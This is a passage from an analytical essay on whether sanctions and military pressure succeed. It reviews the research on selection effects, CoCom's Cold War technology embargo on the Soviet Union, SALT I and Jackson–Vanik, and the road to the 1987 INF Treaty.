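The lists also cover different kinds of disputes. Trade disputes make up 48 percent of TIES, but Pape excludes them. He argues that a government in a trade dispute simply chooses whatever will make it richer, while a government under political sanctions knows that conceding would make it richer and has to decide whether its political aims are worth the loss. TIES also includes 71 threats that the United States made in the early 2000s to get countries that had joined the International Criminal Court to exempt Americans from prosecution. Each threat counts as much in the average as an attempt to stop a nuclear program.

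### Successes that leave no record

A list of imposed sanctions can be misleading if it leaves out the most effective threats. Suppose 20 states are considering a banned weapons program, and a powerful country threatens to sanction any that go ahead. Fifteen depend on that country for trade and drop the idea. The other five trade little with it and go ahead. It sanctions all five, and one gives in. Anyone who studies only the sanctions it imposed will find a success rate of 20 percent. But 16 of the 20 states gave up the program, so the policy worked 80 percent of the time. This is a selection effect, because the cases that scholars see differ systematically from the ones they miss.

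The observed rate can even fall as the policy improves. Suppose the state that gave in late had thought the threat was a bluff. With a clearer threat, it would have dropped its program at the start, along with the other 15. The powerful country would then have sanctioned four states without success. The observed rate would be zero, even though the same 16 states would have given up their programs, all without being sanctioned.

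But the 80 percent figure is correct only if all 15 dependent states would have built the weapons without the threat. If ten of them would have lost interest anyway, the policy changed the decisions of six of the ten states that would otherwise have gone ahead, or 60 percent. If all 15 would have lost interest, the true rate is 20 percent, the same as the observed rate. Selection effects are a good reason to distrust a low success rate, but they don't show how much higher the true rate is.

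In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for such effects in disputes where even successful threats are on record. American law sets out formal steps for threatening sanctions over trade barriers, labor standards and environmental protection, so he could assemble 195 cases. Targets made significant concessions in 67 percent of the 135 cases where the United States threatened sanctions but never imposed them, and in 42 percent of the 60 cases where it did impose them. The gap was widest for labor standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded but none of the seven imposed sanctions did. In trade disputes, the rates were 56 percent for threats alone and 33 percent for imposed sanctions, a difference that could be due to chance.

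The TIES data also suggest, though less strongly, that threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 46 percent of the cases that ended at the threat stage succeeded, compared with 37 percent of those in which a government imposed sanctions.

None of Drezner's 195 cases concerned weapons. Drezner argues that higher stakes would lower the success rates of both threats and imposed sanctions, but that threats would still succeed more often. Russia's dealings with its neighbors in the 1990s offer some support for this. One list had only five cases of Russian sanctions, with a success rate of 40 percent. Drezner, who also searched for threats, found 39 cases and a rate of 59 percent, and notes that some of Russia's threats helped it obtain nuclear weapons from its neighbors. But Drezner also points out that governments hide threats over security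 both when they back down and when they win, so the missing cases must include failures as well as successes.

Selection effects may also explain why governments use sanctions so often despite their record. About 600 sanctions programs were in force in 2023, up from about 200 a decade earlier. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that failed sanctions against one target keep threats against others believable, and that those threats win concessions at very little cost. The argument is plausible but would be hard to disprove, since a government could defend almost any failed sanction this way.

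### Nuclear programs that never began

When the threat of sanctions deters a country from seeking nuclear weapons, the success is hidden because no sanctions are imposed. The political scientist Nicholas Miller looked for such successes in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the 1970s the US Congress began passing laws that required penalties for countries that violated nonproliferation norms, which made American threats more believable. If the threats worked, countries that depended heavily on the United States should have become less likely to start nuclear weapons programs after that. Miller found this pattern in a global sample from 1950 to 2000. Since the late 1970s, only inward-looking governments with few ties to the United States have pursued the bomb.

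Sanctions did much worse against programs that were already running. Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) counts three successes in 22 such cases, or 14 percent. A selection effect would produce this result, because a government that starts a program despite a believable threat has already decided that the bomb is worth the sanctions. Miller expects exceptions where a government has miscalculated. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, started their programs before Congress passed the laws, so they had not expected sanctions.

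Miller counts Taiwan as a success because it eventually gave up its nuclear weapons program under American pressure. Pape removed the 1976 sanctions on Taiwan from the list of successes because Taiwan kept reprocessing nuclear fuel, which can yield plutonium for bombs. The verdict depends partly on how long after the sanctions one judges the result.

Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-9*, found Miller's book mostly convincing but raised several objections. Miller divides the data only six years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and Matthew Fuhrmann doubts that statistics can fully separate the treaty's influence from that of the American laws. Miller got similar results after accounting for which countries had joined, but the treaty's existence may also have made it easier to organize sanctions against any country. Julia Macdonald points out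 that the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their restrictions in the same years, so some countries may have held back because they couldn't buy what they needed rather than because of the threat of sanctions. According to some accounts, however, those restrictions had little effect before the 1990s.

Jayita Sarkar adds that Washington often made exceptions to its own policy. For instance, it largely ignored Pakistan's nuclear program while it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Macdonald also wants more evidence of what the targets believed, since Miller has to infer much of it from whether they complied. These objections leave the size of the effect uncertain, but fear of sanctions probably did deter some of the countries most dependent on the United States. Those countries changed the most, which the treaty and the export restrictions do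 not easily explain, since both applied to America's friends and outsiders alike.

Miller also concludes that inducements work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe is not persuaded, because France and Pakistan expected to receive the benefits on offer whether or not they stopped their programs, and an unconditional benefit gives a government no more reason to change its policy than denial does.

Deterrence also depends on assurance. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, Miller warned that American assurances were losing credibility because the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries, including Libya, that had taken steps to limit their weapons programs. The deterrent effect Miller found in data up to 2000 may therefore have weakened since.

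### What makes success more likely

Scholars have proposed many influences on whether sanctions succeed and have often contradicted one another, partly because most report the results of a single statistical model. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) tested 18 proposed factors on 842 cases from an earlier version of TIES, running a regression for each of the 262,143 possible combinations of factors. A regression estimates how closely each factor is associated with success while holding the other factors in the model constant. They called a factor robust if its link with success was statistically significant whichever other factors they included.

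Only a high cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution passed this test for threats, for imposed sanctions and for both together. Having several countries impose the sanctions made no systematic difference in itself. In the later version of TIES, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 percent of the time and sanctions by one country 31 percent, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the number of countries from the effect of institutions. An institution may help because its rules hold a coalition together. Or institutions may act mainly against countries that are already isolated, in which case their involvement would be correlated with success without causing it.

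Other factors mattered only in some models or at one stage. Trade dependence on the coercer was associated with success once sanctions were in force, but had no clear link with the success of threats. Financial sanctions, and sanctions tied to demands on several issues, tended to fail when threatened but succeed once imposed. Offering a reward seemed to help threats but not imposed sanctions. Bapat and colleagues suspect another selection effect, in which targets that a reward can win over give in before sanctions begin, leaving only the stubborn ones.

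Even the finding about costs may be biased, because the people who code these cases know how each one ended and may be more likely to call a target's losses severe if it gave in. Felbermayr and colleagues add that coercers may fail to weigh those losses against what is at stake for the target.

### Rival powers and arms control

These averages mostly describe large countries putting pressure on small ones. Felbermayr and colleagues find that the larger a country is relative to another, the more likely it is to impose sanctions on it. Both robust predictors are harder to achieve against a large rival. Such a rival can often limit its losses by finding other customers. In early 2023 China and India bought about 75 percent of Russia's crude oil exports, up from 26 percent in 2021. Russia and China can also veto any UN sanctions against themselves, although other institutions may still act. Sanctions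 have usually cost the countries that impose them little, partly because those countries were larger than their targets.

Rivalry may make concessions less likely. In earlier work, Drezner argued that the commitment problem Fearon describes is worse between governments that expect further conflict, so that sanctions between them end in deadlock. But Bapat and colleagues found that rivalry had no systematic effect. Drezner's argument may be wrong, or coercers may demand less of rivals. Sechser's model predicts that coercers will demand less of any target they believe to be tough. Few of the rivalries in the data are between great powers, so the averages are a poor guide to disputes between them.

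The datasets' categories also fit arms control poorly. The Global Sanctions Database sorts goals into nine categories, none of which is arms control. TIES has a category for ending weapons proliferation, which Bapat and colleagues grouped with other serious issues such as human rights and territory. Threats over these issues succeeded more often than threats over less serious ones, but threats and imposed sanctions taken together tended to be less successful when these issues were at stake.

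An arms control treaty usually limits both sides, so it would probably appear in TIES as a negotiated settlement, which counts as a success only under the broad definition. Morgan and colleagues also close a case on the day the target satisfies the coercer. A country that froze its missile program and resumed it two years later would still count as a success, so the rates don't measure whether restraint lasts.

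The evidence on technology embargoes is weaker still. Bapat and colleagues found that threats to restrict exports did somewhat worse than other threats, but the difference was not statistically significant in about half of their models. Hufbauer and colleagues counted ten attempts to weaken an opponent's military, and the only two successes were the Allied economic campaigns of the world wars. Pape does not regard a strategic embargo, which is a form of denial, as a sanction. He judges economic warfare in general by the change in the opponent's military production, which none of these success rates measures.

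## CoCom technology controls and the Soviet Union, 1949–1994

The United States and its allies kept a strategic embargo on the Soviet Union and other communist countries for 45 years, the longest of the Cold War. They coordinated it through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in Paris. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, by the American diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton, quotes Schelling's 1958 account of the purpose of export controls: "to reduce the military strength of another country" by enough to justify their cost. The Soviet Union could not satisfy a government with that aim except by ceasing to be a military rival. CoCom therefore served mainly to deny the Soviet Union technology, though the long embargo may still have affected what Soviet leaders were willing to sign.

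### A club without a treaty

*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of *Technology and East-West Trade* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), describes how CoCom worked. CoCom rested on no treaty and probably on no written agreement. Seven countries, including the United States, Britain and France, began operating it in January 1950. West Germany joined that year and Japan in 1953. Members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. They kept its proceedings secret, partly because some governments might have had to leave if their publics had learned more about it.

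At first the allies went along with the controls largely because they needed American money. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Congress then threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped banned goods to the communist bloc. No president carried out the threat, and OTA could not tell whether this was because it had worked or because officials wanted to avoid quarrels with allies. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and this leverage was fading.

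CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, for nuclear materials and reactors, and for industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They agreed not to sell some of these products, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to monitor how buyers used the rest. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

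A company that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to seek an exception. National representatives met weekly to consider these requests, and a single objection could block one. CoCom could not punish a member that went ahead anyway. Governments openly overrode the committee, citing national interest, only about a dozen times in 30 years, but they often kept awkward cases away from it. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it took the matter directly to other governments.

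### Détente and the tightening after Afghanistan

CoCom allowed far more trade during détente, the easing of Cold War tensions that began in the late 1960s. The value of the exceptions it approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. In 1974 it turned down only 12 of 1,380 requests. The United States was the strictest member and objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed in 1977. Yet American companies sought about half of all exceptions, probably because they led the world in computers.

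After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop approving exceptions for the Soviet Union. Ronald Reagan then pressed them to rebuild the whole system. In January 1982 CoCom held its first meeting of ministers in 25 years, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987). Over the next three years members added chipmaking equipment, robotics and software to the list and agreed to drop less powerful computers from it.

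The allies were much less willing to use trade to punish Soviet political conduct. In 1978 Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS to protest Moscow's treatment of dissidents, and a French company eventually won the contract. A bigger quarrel followed after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, when Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made the equipment under American licenses. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honor the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

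The United States had also proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the CoCom list. The National Academies warned that such proposals could endanger the embargo on goods that mattered to the Soviet military, and advised keeping political punishment out of CoCom. This was sound advice for preserving the coalition, because members could agree that Soviet forces were a threat without agreeing on what Moscow should do about Poland or Afghanistan. But keeping political punishment out also made CoCom poorly suited to bargaining, which would have required members to agree on what to demand and on when Moscow had met the demand.

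Companies in two member countries committed the most notorious breach. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for making ship propellers, and the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the controls. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian exports as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict.

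The new propellers made Soviet submarines quieter and substantially harder to track, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991). The cost to the United States is less clear. The machines sold for about $17 million, and an often-repeated estimate put the damage at $30 billion. Merton points out that this estimate relied mainly on the exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. CoCom had no penalties of its own, so Congress responded by threatening allied companies with a 1988 law that would shut those convicted of such sales out of the American market for two to five years.

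### What the controls did to Soviet technology

The best evidence on Soviet acquisitions came from a KGB officer code-named Farewell, who passed documents to the West in 1981. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) describes them. Soviet agencies reported that between 1976 and 1980 they had fully met more than 3,500 requests from industry for Western hardware and documents, about half of the total. By their own estimate, about 70 percent of what they obtained was under Western export controls. That share was about the same over the next five years, when controls were tighter. Officials may have exaggerated their successes to impress their superiors, but even half as many would mean that a large amount of controlled technology got past the embargo.

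The Academies' panel, which reviewed intelligence evidence, concluded that espionage was the Soviet Union's most damaging way of acquiring Western technology. Export controls do little to stop a spy from copying a secret design. The next most damaging was diversion, in which someone buys unclassified goods and secretly ships them to a banned destination. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly ran more than 75 companies for this purpose. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven American VAX computers, which engineers could use to design microchips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

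The Soviet Union remained about five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses. The National Academies reported in 1991 that the United States led in 15 of 20 military-related fields, up from 13 in 1986. The gap was often much smaller in fielded weapons, because the Soviet military had first claim on money, scientists and equipment.

According to Merton, the CIA estimated in 1986 that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind the American one, and called export controls only "possibly" a factor. The agency put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Factory managers ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their quotas. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. Soviet organizations also bid against one another for scarce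 Western machines. Galeev and Sastry found a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all seeking the same IBM computer.

In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to import and copy foreign computers and to cut back its own research. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, stresses that this happened within months of the United States agreeing to let Eastern Europe license production lines for low-performance computers. In this account, the West held back its best machines but sold enough to make copying attractive, and Soviet engineers spent years reproducing designs that were already out of date. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." But Soviet computers were already well behind by 1967, which was a large part of the reason the leadership chose to copy.

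The controls therefore probably lengthened a lag that would have existed anyway, though nobody has managed to measure by how much. They mattered most for the few machines that make other machines, because a precision grinder or milling machine can turn out parts for years, while a stolen chip is hard to copy without the factory that made it.

### SALT I and the opening of trade

The first big arms control agreements came when the embargo was loosening, which suggests that technological denial was not what got Moscow to accept limits on its weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, the year Congress replaced its 1949 export control law with one more favorable to trade. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against long-range missiles, and the SALT I interim agreement, which froze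 the number of launchers for such missiles. CoCom approved $124 million in exceptions that year, up from $19 million in 1969. In October the two governments signed a trade agreement that promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs.

The timing doesn't prove that trade produced the treaties. The Soviet Union had just caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so it could freeze their number without accepting inferiority, and it was worried about China. It also faced American military pressure. In 1969 the Senate had narrowly approved a missile defense system, which gave Moscow a reason to want limits on such systems. The old trade restrictions may also have helped indirectly by giving Nixon something to offer. He and Henry Kissinger held back trade concessions in the hope of Soviet cooperation on other issues, including Vietnam. Still, SALT I and the ABM Treaty show that Moscow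 would accept limits without a tighter embargo.

The United States soon tried tying trade to an explicit demand, though it concerned emigration rather than weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated emigrants a heavy exit tax, which fell mainly on Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The proposal seemed to work while it was still only a threat. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973 and let almost 35,000 Jews leave that year.

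The demand grew and became public in October 1974, when Jackson announced that he expected 60,000 exit visas a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denied in writing that Moscow had promised that number. Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment that December and separately capped new Export-Import Bank lending to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. In January 1975 Moscow renounced the trade agreement, and about 13,000 Jews left the Soviet Union that year.

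The Soviet Union had little to gain by meeting the Jackson-Vanik amendment's demands on emigration. The US Office of Technology Assessment judged that the lack of normal tariffs was mostly a symbolic barrier to Soviet exports. Credit mattered more, and all Soviet orders for complete American factories came during the short period when the Export-Import Bank could finance them. But other countries were eager to lend. In 1977 West Germany and France provided about $7 billion in official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe and Japan nearly $5 billion, while the United States provided $945 million. The Soviet Union also had little assurance that the amendment would be lifted if it complied. Congress did not lift it from Russia until 2012, some two decades after Russians had gained the right to leave, although presidents had long kept it from taking effect.

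The dispute did not stop arms control. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a second SALT treaty in November 1974, and Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. Jewish emigration reached a record of about 51,000 that year, when Moscow wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. The invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance of ratification and led to the stricter CoCom rules.

### Did isolation push Moscow to retreat?

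In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that isolation from the world economy made the Soviet Union's rivalry with the West too expensive, and so pushed Mikhail Gorbachev toward cutting its military and foreign commitments. If so, denying the Soviet Union technology could have helped bring about arms control even with no demand attached.

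The Soviet Union had been isolated since the 1920s, but its isolation became especially costly in the 1980s. One explanation is that Western production changed. New technology had become so expensive and complicated that companies began to develop it jointly and spread their factories across many countries. One study of information technology and biotechnology counted an average of 6.5 new alliances between companies a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in 1984–87. More than 90 percent of such alliances were among companies in Western Europe, Japan and North America. They were most common in fields with military uses, such as computers, aerospace and telecommunications. The Soviet Union had to develop nearly everything within its own bloc, while its economy, at best 57 percent as large as the American one, was falling further behind.

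Gorbachev first tried to catch up by moving ideas from the defense industry into civilian factories and working more closely with Eastern Europe. By 1987 both efforts had clearly failed, and his government legalized foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s. But Western governments would not relax their restrictions while the Soviet Union remained a threat. Brooks and Wohlforth find that Soviet officials understood this, including conservatives from the defense industry who had no sympathy for liberal ideas. Soviet Marshal Sergei Akhromeev told Secretary of State George Shultz in December 1987 that his country was in trouble. "That is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF," he said, referring to the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He added that the Soviet Union wanted to be part of the modern world and could not "continue to be isolated".

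The remarks tie the treaty to the country's troubles in general rather than to isolation in particular. They also come from the memoirs of Shultz, who had lectured Gorbachev on the harm isolation did. A Soviet marshal seeking better relations also had reason to tell an American what he wanted to hear. Many former Soviet officials offer stronger support, having told interviewers or written in their memoirs that the country could no longer afford its position. But most of them stressed the overall burden of military spending, and export controls were only one reason that burden was heavy.

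Robert English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, argues that Brooks and Wohlforth give too much weight to economics and too little to Gorbachev and his fellow reformers. English accepts that decline was necessary for the reforms but denies that it was sufficient. The reformers acted partly from ideals, and hard-liners, who did not agree that the country had to retreat, tried to delay arms control. Earlier leaders had also seen signs of decline and muddled through.

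In their reply, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth say they never claimed that retrenchment was inevitable, only that economic pressure made it the most likely response. They note that English himself thinks economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with hard-liners, and that he doesn't estimate how likely the alternatives were. This is a reasonable defense, but it narrows the dispute. If economic pressure made retrenchment likely and Gorbachev determined how far and how fast it went, both sides have explained part of the outcome.

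Neither side's case shows that CoCom caused much of the isolation. Soviet law kept out foreign investors until 1987. OTA found that the main obstacle to East–West trade was the communist countries' failure to make goods that could compete in Western markets, which left them short of money for imports. Without CoCom, the Soviet Union would have bought more and better machines, but it would still have been largely cut off from the alliances and investment that Brooks and Wohlforth describe. The best case for CoCom is that freer access to Western technology might have let Soviet leaders modernize their forces without giving up the rivalry.

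This process also differs from coercive bargaining. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that retrenchment made sense even if the West offered nothing in return, because it freed money and scientists at home. That would explain why Gorbachev began cutting forces without firm promises of access to Western technology. Isolation had made the arms race less worthwhile, so he did not need the assurance that governments usually want before giving in to a threat.

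### CoCom by the three tests

CoCom fails the first test, because there is no sign that it brought Moscow into negotiations. Soviet negotiators agreed to the test ban in 1963 and began SALT in 1969 for other reasons, and CoCom had nothing to offer them in exchange for talking. It also had no visible part in reaching the SALT I and ABM agreements. It may have contributed a little to the treaties of Gorbachev's time by making the rivalry more expensive, but so did the American arms buildup and the failings of the Soviet economy. Lasting restraint is the hardest test to judge, because the Soviet Union collapsed three years after Gorbachev announced a cut of half a million troops in December 1988, and nobody can know how long a surviving Soviet government would have continued that restraint.

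Technology controls were slow to ease even when Moscow did what the West had asked. Washington had adopted its "no exceptions" rule because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the summer of 1988, with the Soviet withdrawal about half complete, NATO allies led by Britain asked the United States to relax the rule. The Pentagon argued that national security justified the rule whether or not the troops left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sanctions Against the Soviets May Be the Hottest Potato on Bush's Plate*. A Soviet official who had argued for withdrawal as a way to get Western technology would have had little relief to point to.

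The large changes to CoCom's controls came only after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. In May 1990 George H. W. Bush proposed a far shorter control list. The White House (1990) attributed the proposal to the changes in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and the allies agreed on a new system a year later. CoCom closed on March 31, 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

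## The American arms buildup and the INF Treaty, 1979–1987

CoCom's members never told Moscow how to end their embargo, but NATO attached an explicit condition to its missile deployment. In December 1979, it decided to station 572 American nuclear missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 unless negotiations first dealt with the Soviet missiles that threatened the region. In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to Granieri's *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until November 1987, saw the treaty as proof that one could negotiate from strength.

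Two kinds of American pressure preceded the treaty. NATO offered to trade away its missiles in Europe. Reagan's wider military buildup came with no such offer, and he refused to bargain over its most ambitious part, a planned defense against nuclear missiles.

### An offer that Moscow refused

The Soviet Union began deploying its SS-20 missiles in 1976. Each carried three warheads and could hit Western Europe but not the American mainland. Vitaly Kataev, a party official who oversaw the defense industry, later said that a few party secretaries and the defense minister had made the decision without expert advice, while missile designers and factories pushed for it. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton cite this as an example of how the arms industry drove Soviet decisions with little thought for the political consequences.

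NATO planned to answer with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, according to *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker. The Pershing II worried Moscow most because it could reach Soviet territory quickly. NATO's experts estimated its flight time at 15 to 20 minutes, while Soviet officials estimated 5 to 8. Soviet sensors needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch, so on either estimate the leadership would have had little or no time to respond.

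On November 18, 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow dismantled its SS-20s and its older SS-4 and SS-5 missiles. Weinberger's Pentagon had borrowed this "zero option" from the Europeans. Secretary of State Alexander Haig argued against it because he thought it could not serve as a basis for negotiation. Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* recounts that the Kremlin called it a "propaganda ploy". Moscow had little reason to accept, because it would have given up hundreds of working missiles in return for the cancellation of American ones that were not yet in place and that protesters in Western Europe might still stop.

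In July 1982, during a walk in the woods near Geneva, the negotiators Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky worked out an informal plan that allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and ruled out the Pershing II. Neither government adopted it, and Moscow rejected it that September. In March 1983 Reagan proposed an equal ceiling of between 50 and 450 warheads, and Moscow refused again. The historian Kieninger, who credits the treaty to a combination of strength and diplomacy, thinks Soviet leaders were betting that NATO would not go through with the deployment.

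The Soviet Union failed to keep the new American missiles out of West Germany. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised Reagan to put them up "even if I have to do it all by myself". The first ones arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Reagan had been ready for this. He had written in his diary that October, "We can't keep changing our proposals every time they say nyet."

### From the walkout to the treaty

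Moscow said it would not return while the missiles stayed. But in January 1985 it agreed to new talks, which opened that March, even though more American missiles were on their way. The historian Vladislav Zubok, in Boston Review, writes that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, wanted to resume talks and was particularly concerned about two American programs, the Pershing II and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Reagan had announced SDI in March 1983 as a research program to develop space-based lasers that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. American pressure therefore has a mixed record on starting talks, because the deployments drove Moscow away for more than a year before they and SDI gave it a reason to come back.

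Gorbachev became Soviet leader just as the talks reopened. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, with intermediate-range missiles in Europe among the first to go. He and Reagan met that October in Reykjavik, Iceland. There Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demand that British and French weapons count toward the American total, and accepted the removal of all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cuts to those in Soviet Asia. But he would agree to this only as part of a package that kept SDI in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit collapsed. Afterward, in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan called this linkage "a major step backward" and said it was meant to kill SDI.

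On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev offered a treaty on intermediate-range missiles separate from the other arms issues under negotiation. American negotiators had a draft ready within four days, according to a chronology released by the CIA. In April Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that he would also give up missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometers, and in July he added the intermediate-range missiles in Asia. Kohl removed a last obstacle in August by promising to scrap West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on December 8.

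The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The table uses the figures in Gassert and colleagues.

| Range | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate (above 1,000 km) | 677: 234 Pershing II and 443 cruise missiles | 889: 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5 and 80 cruise missiles |
| Shorter (500–1,000 km) | 169 Pershing IA | 957: 718 SS-12 and 239 SS-23 |
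| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

Both countries finished destroying the missiles banned by the treaty by the end of May 1991, with inspectors watching. For 13 years, each could also inspect the other's declared missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, and keep inspectors continuously outside one missile factory. Earlier Soviet governments had resisted such inspections, but in 1987 Gorbachev offered Shultz even more inspection than the Americans would accept, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019).

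The INF Treaty left out missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let both sides reuse the warheads from the missiles they destroyed. It covered only 3 or 4 percent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Still, it abolished a whole class of weapons, whereas earlier agreements such as SALT I had only set caps.

### What the missiles in Europe bought

There is good evidence that the American deployments gave the West something to trade. While preparing for Reykjavik, Gorbachev described the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple", and he used nearly the same image in his memoirs to explain what the treaty had achieved. In the summer of 1986, Soviet military experts warned him about the American missiles and suggested eliminating both the Pershings and the SS-20s. He had to protect the proposal because much of the military establishment opposed it.

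The Soviet General Staff also wanted the Pershings gone. Its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, had secretly begun the plan for nuclear abolition that Gorbachev announced in 1986. Savranskaya and Blanton see in it a clear military aim of ridding Europe of Western nuclear weapons while keeping the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks. They also report that the Soviet military supported the final treaty because it removed the weapons that threatened them most, although many officers objected to including the shorter-range missiles.

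The trade met several conditions that George and Pauly consider important for coercion. NATO had said from the start that it wanted limits on one kind of missile. Moscow could comply without endangering the Communist Party's rule, and both sides would destroy their missiles under inspection, so neither had to rely on the other's promise. Rebuilding and redeploying hundreds of missiles would also take years, whereas a government can reimpose sanctions by signing an order.

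The SS-20s were also less useful to Moscow than one might assume from their number. Soviet war plans called for armies to advance up to 150 kilometers a day across Europe. Studies by a General Staff institute in 1968 and 1972 found that armies on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Planners concluded that a nuclear war would cancel out the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. They could not say so openly because of Party doctrine, but their conclusion meant that a new leader could give up the missiles without losing a usable plan for victory.

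Gorbachev might have withdrawn some SS-20s even if NATO had deployed nothing. He was willing to act unilaterally on nuclear tests, which he stopped from July 1985 until February 1987 although Washington refused to join the moratorium. But his generals resisted eliminating the SS-20s even when the Pershings were part of the bargain. If the United States had had no Pershing IIs to scrap in return, he would have found it much harder to justify scrapping all 654 SS-20s. So the deployments probably contributed to the agreement, and they certainly shaped its terms.

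The deployments also brought risks. In the account Granieri summarizes, Soviet leaders were so nervous in November 1983 that they thought a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be preparation for an attack. If they had acted on that fear, the deployments would not be cited as a success today.

### Whether the wider buildup forced Moscow to bargain

Reagan thought a general military buildup would bring Moscow to an agreement. He planned to spend $1.5 trillion on defense over four years, increasing spending by about 7 percent a year. "Unless we demonstrate the will to rebuild our strength," he said in 1982, the Soviets "have little incentive to negotiate". Fischer accepts that Reagan sincerely meant the buildup to lead to arms reductions, but argues that it rested on a mistake, because the Kremlin already wanted to end the arms race for its own military and financial reasons.

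Soviet behavior in the early 1980s fits Fischer's view better than Reagan's. Moscow was already negotiating in 1981, when the buildup had barely begun, and left the talks in 1983, when relations were at their worst. Under Yuri Andropov and then Konstantin Chernenko, it made no concessions comparable to those of 1986 and 1987. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" and had the opposite effect from the one Washington intended. Dobrynin was not neutral, having spent years trying to improve relations, but the walkout and the deadlock that followed support his judgment.

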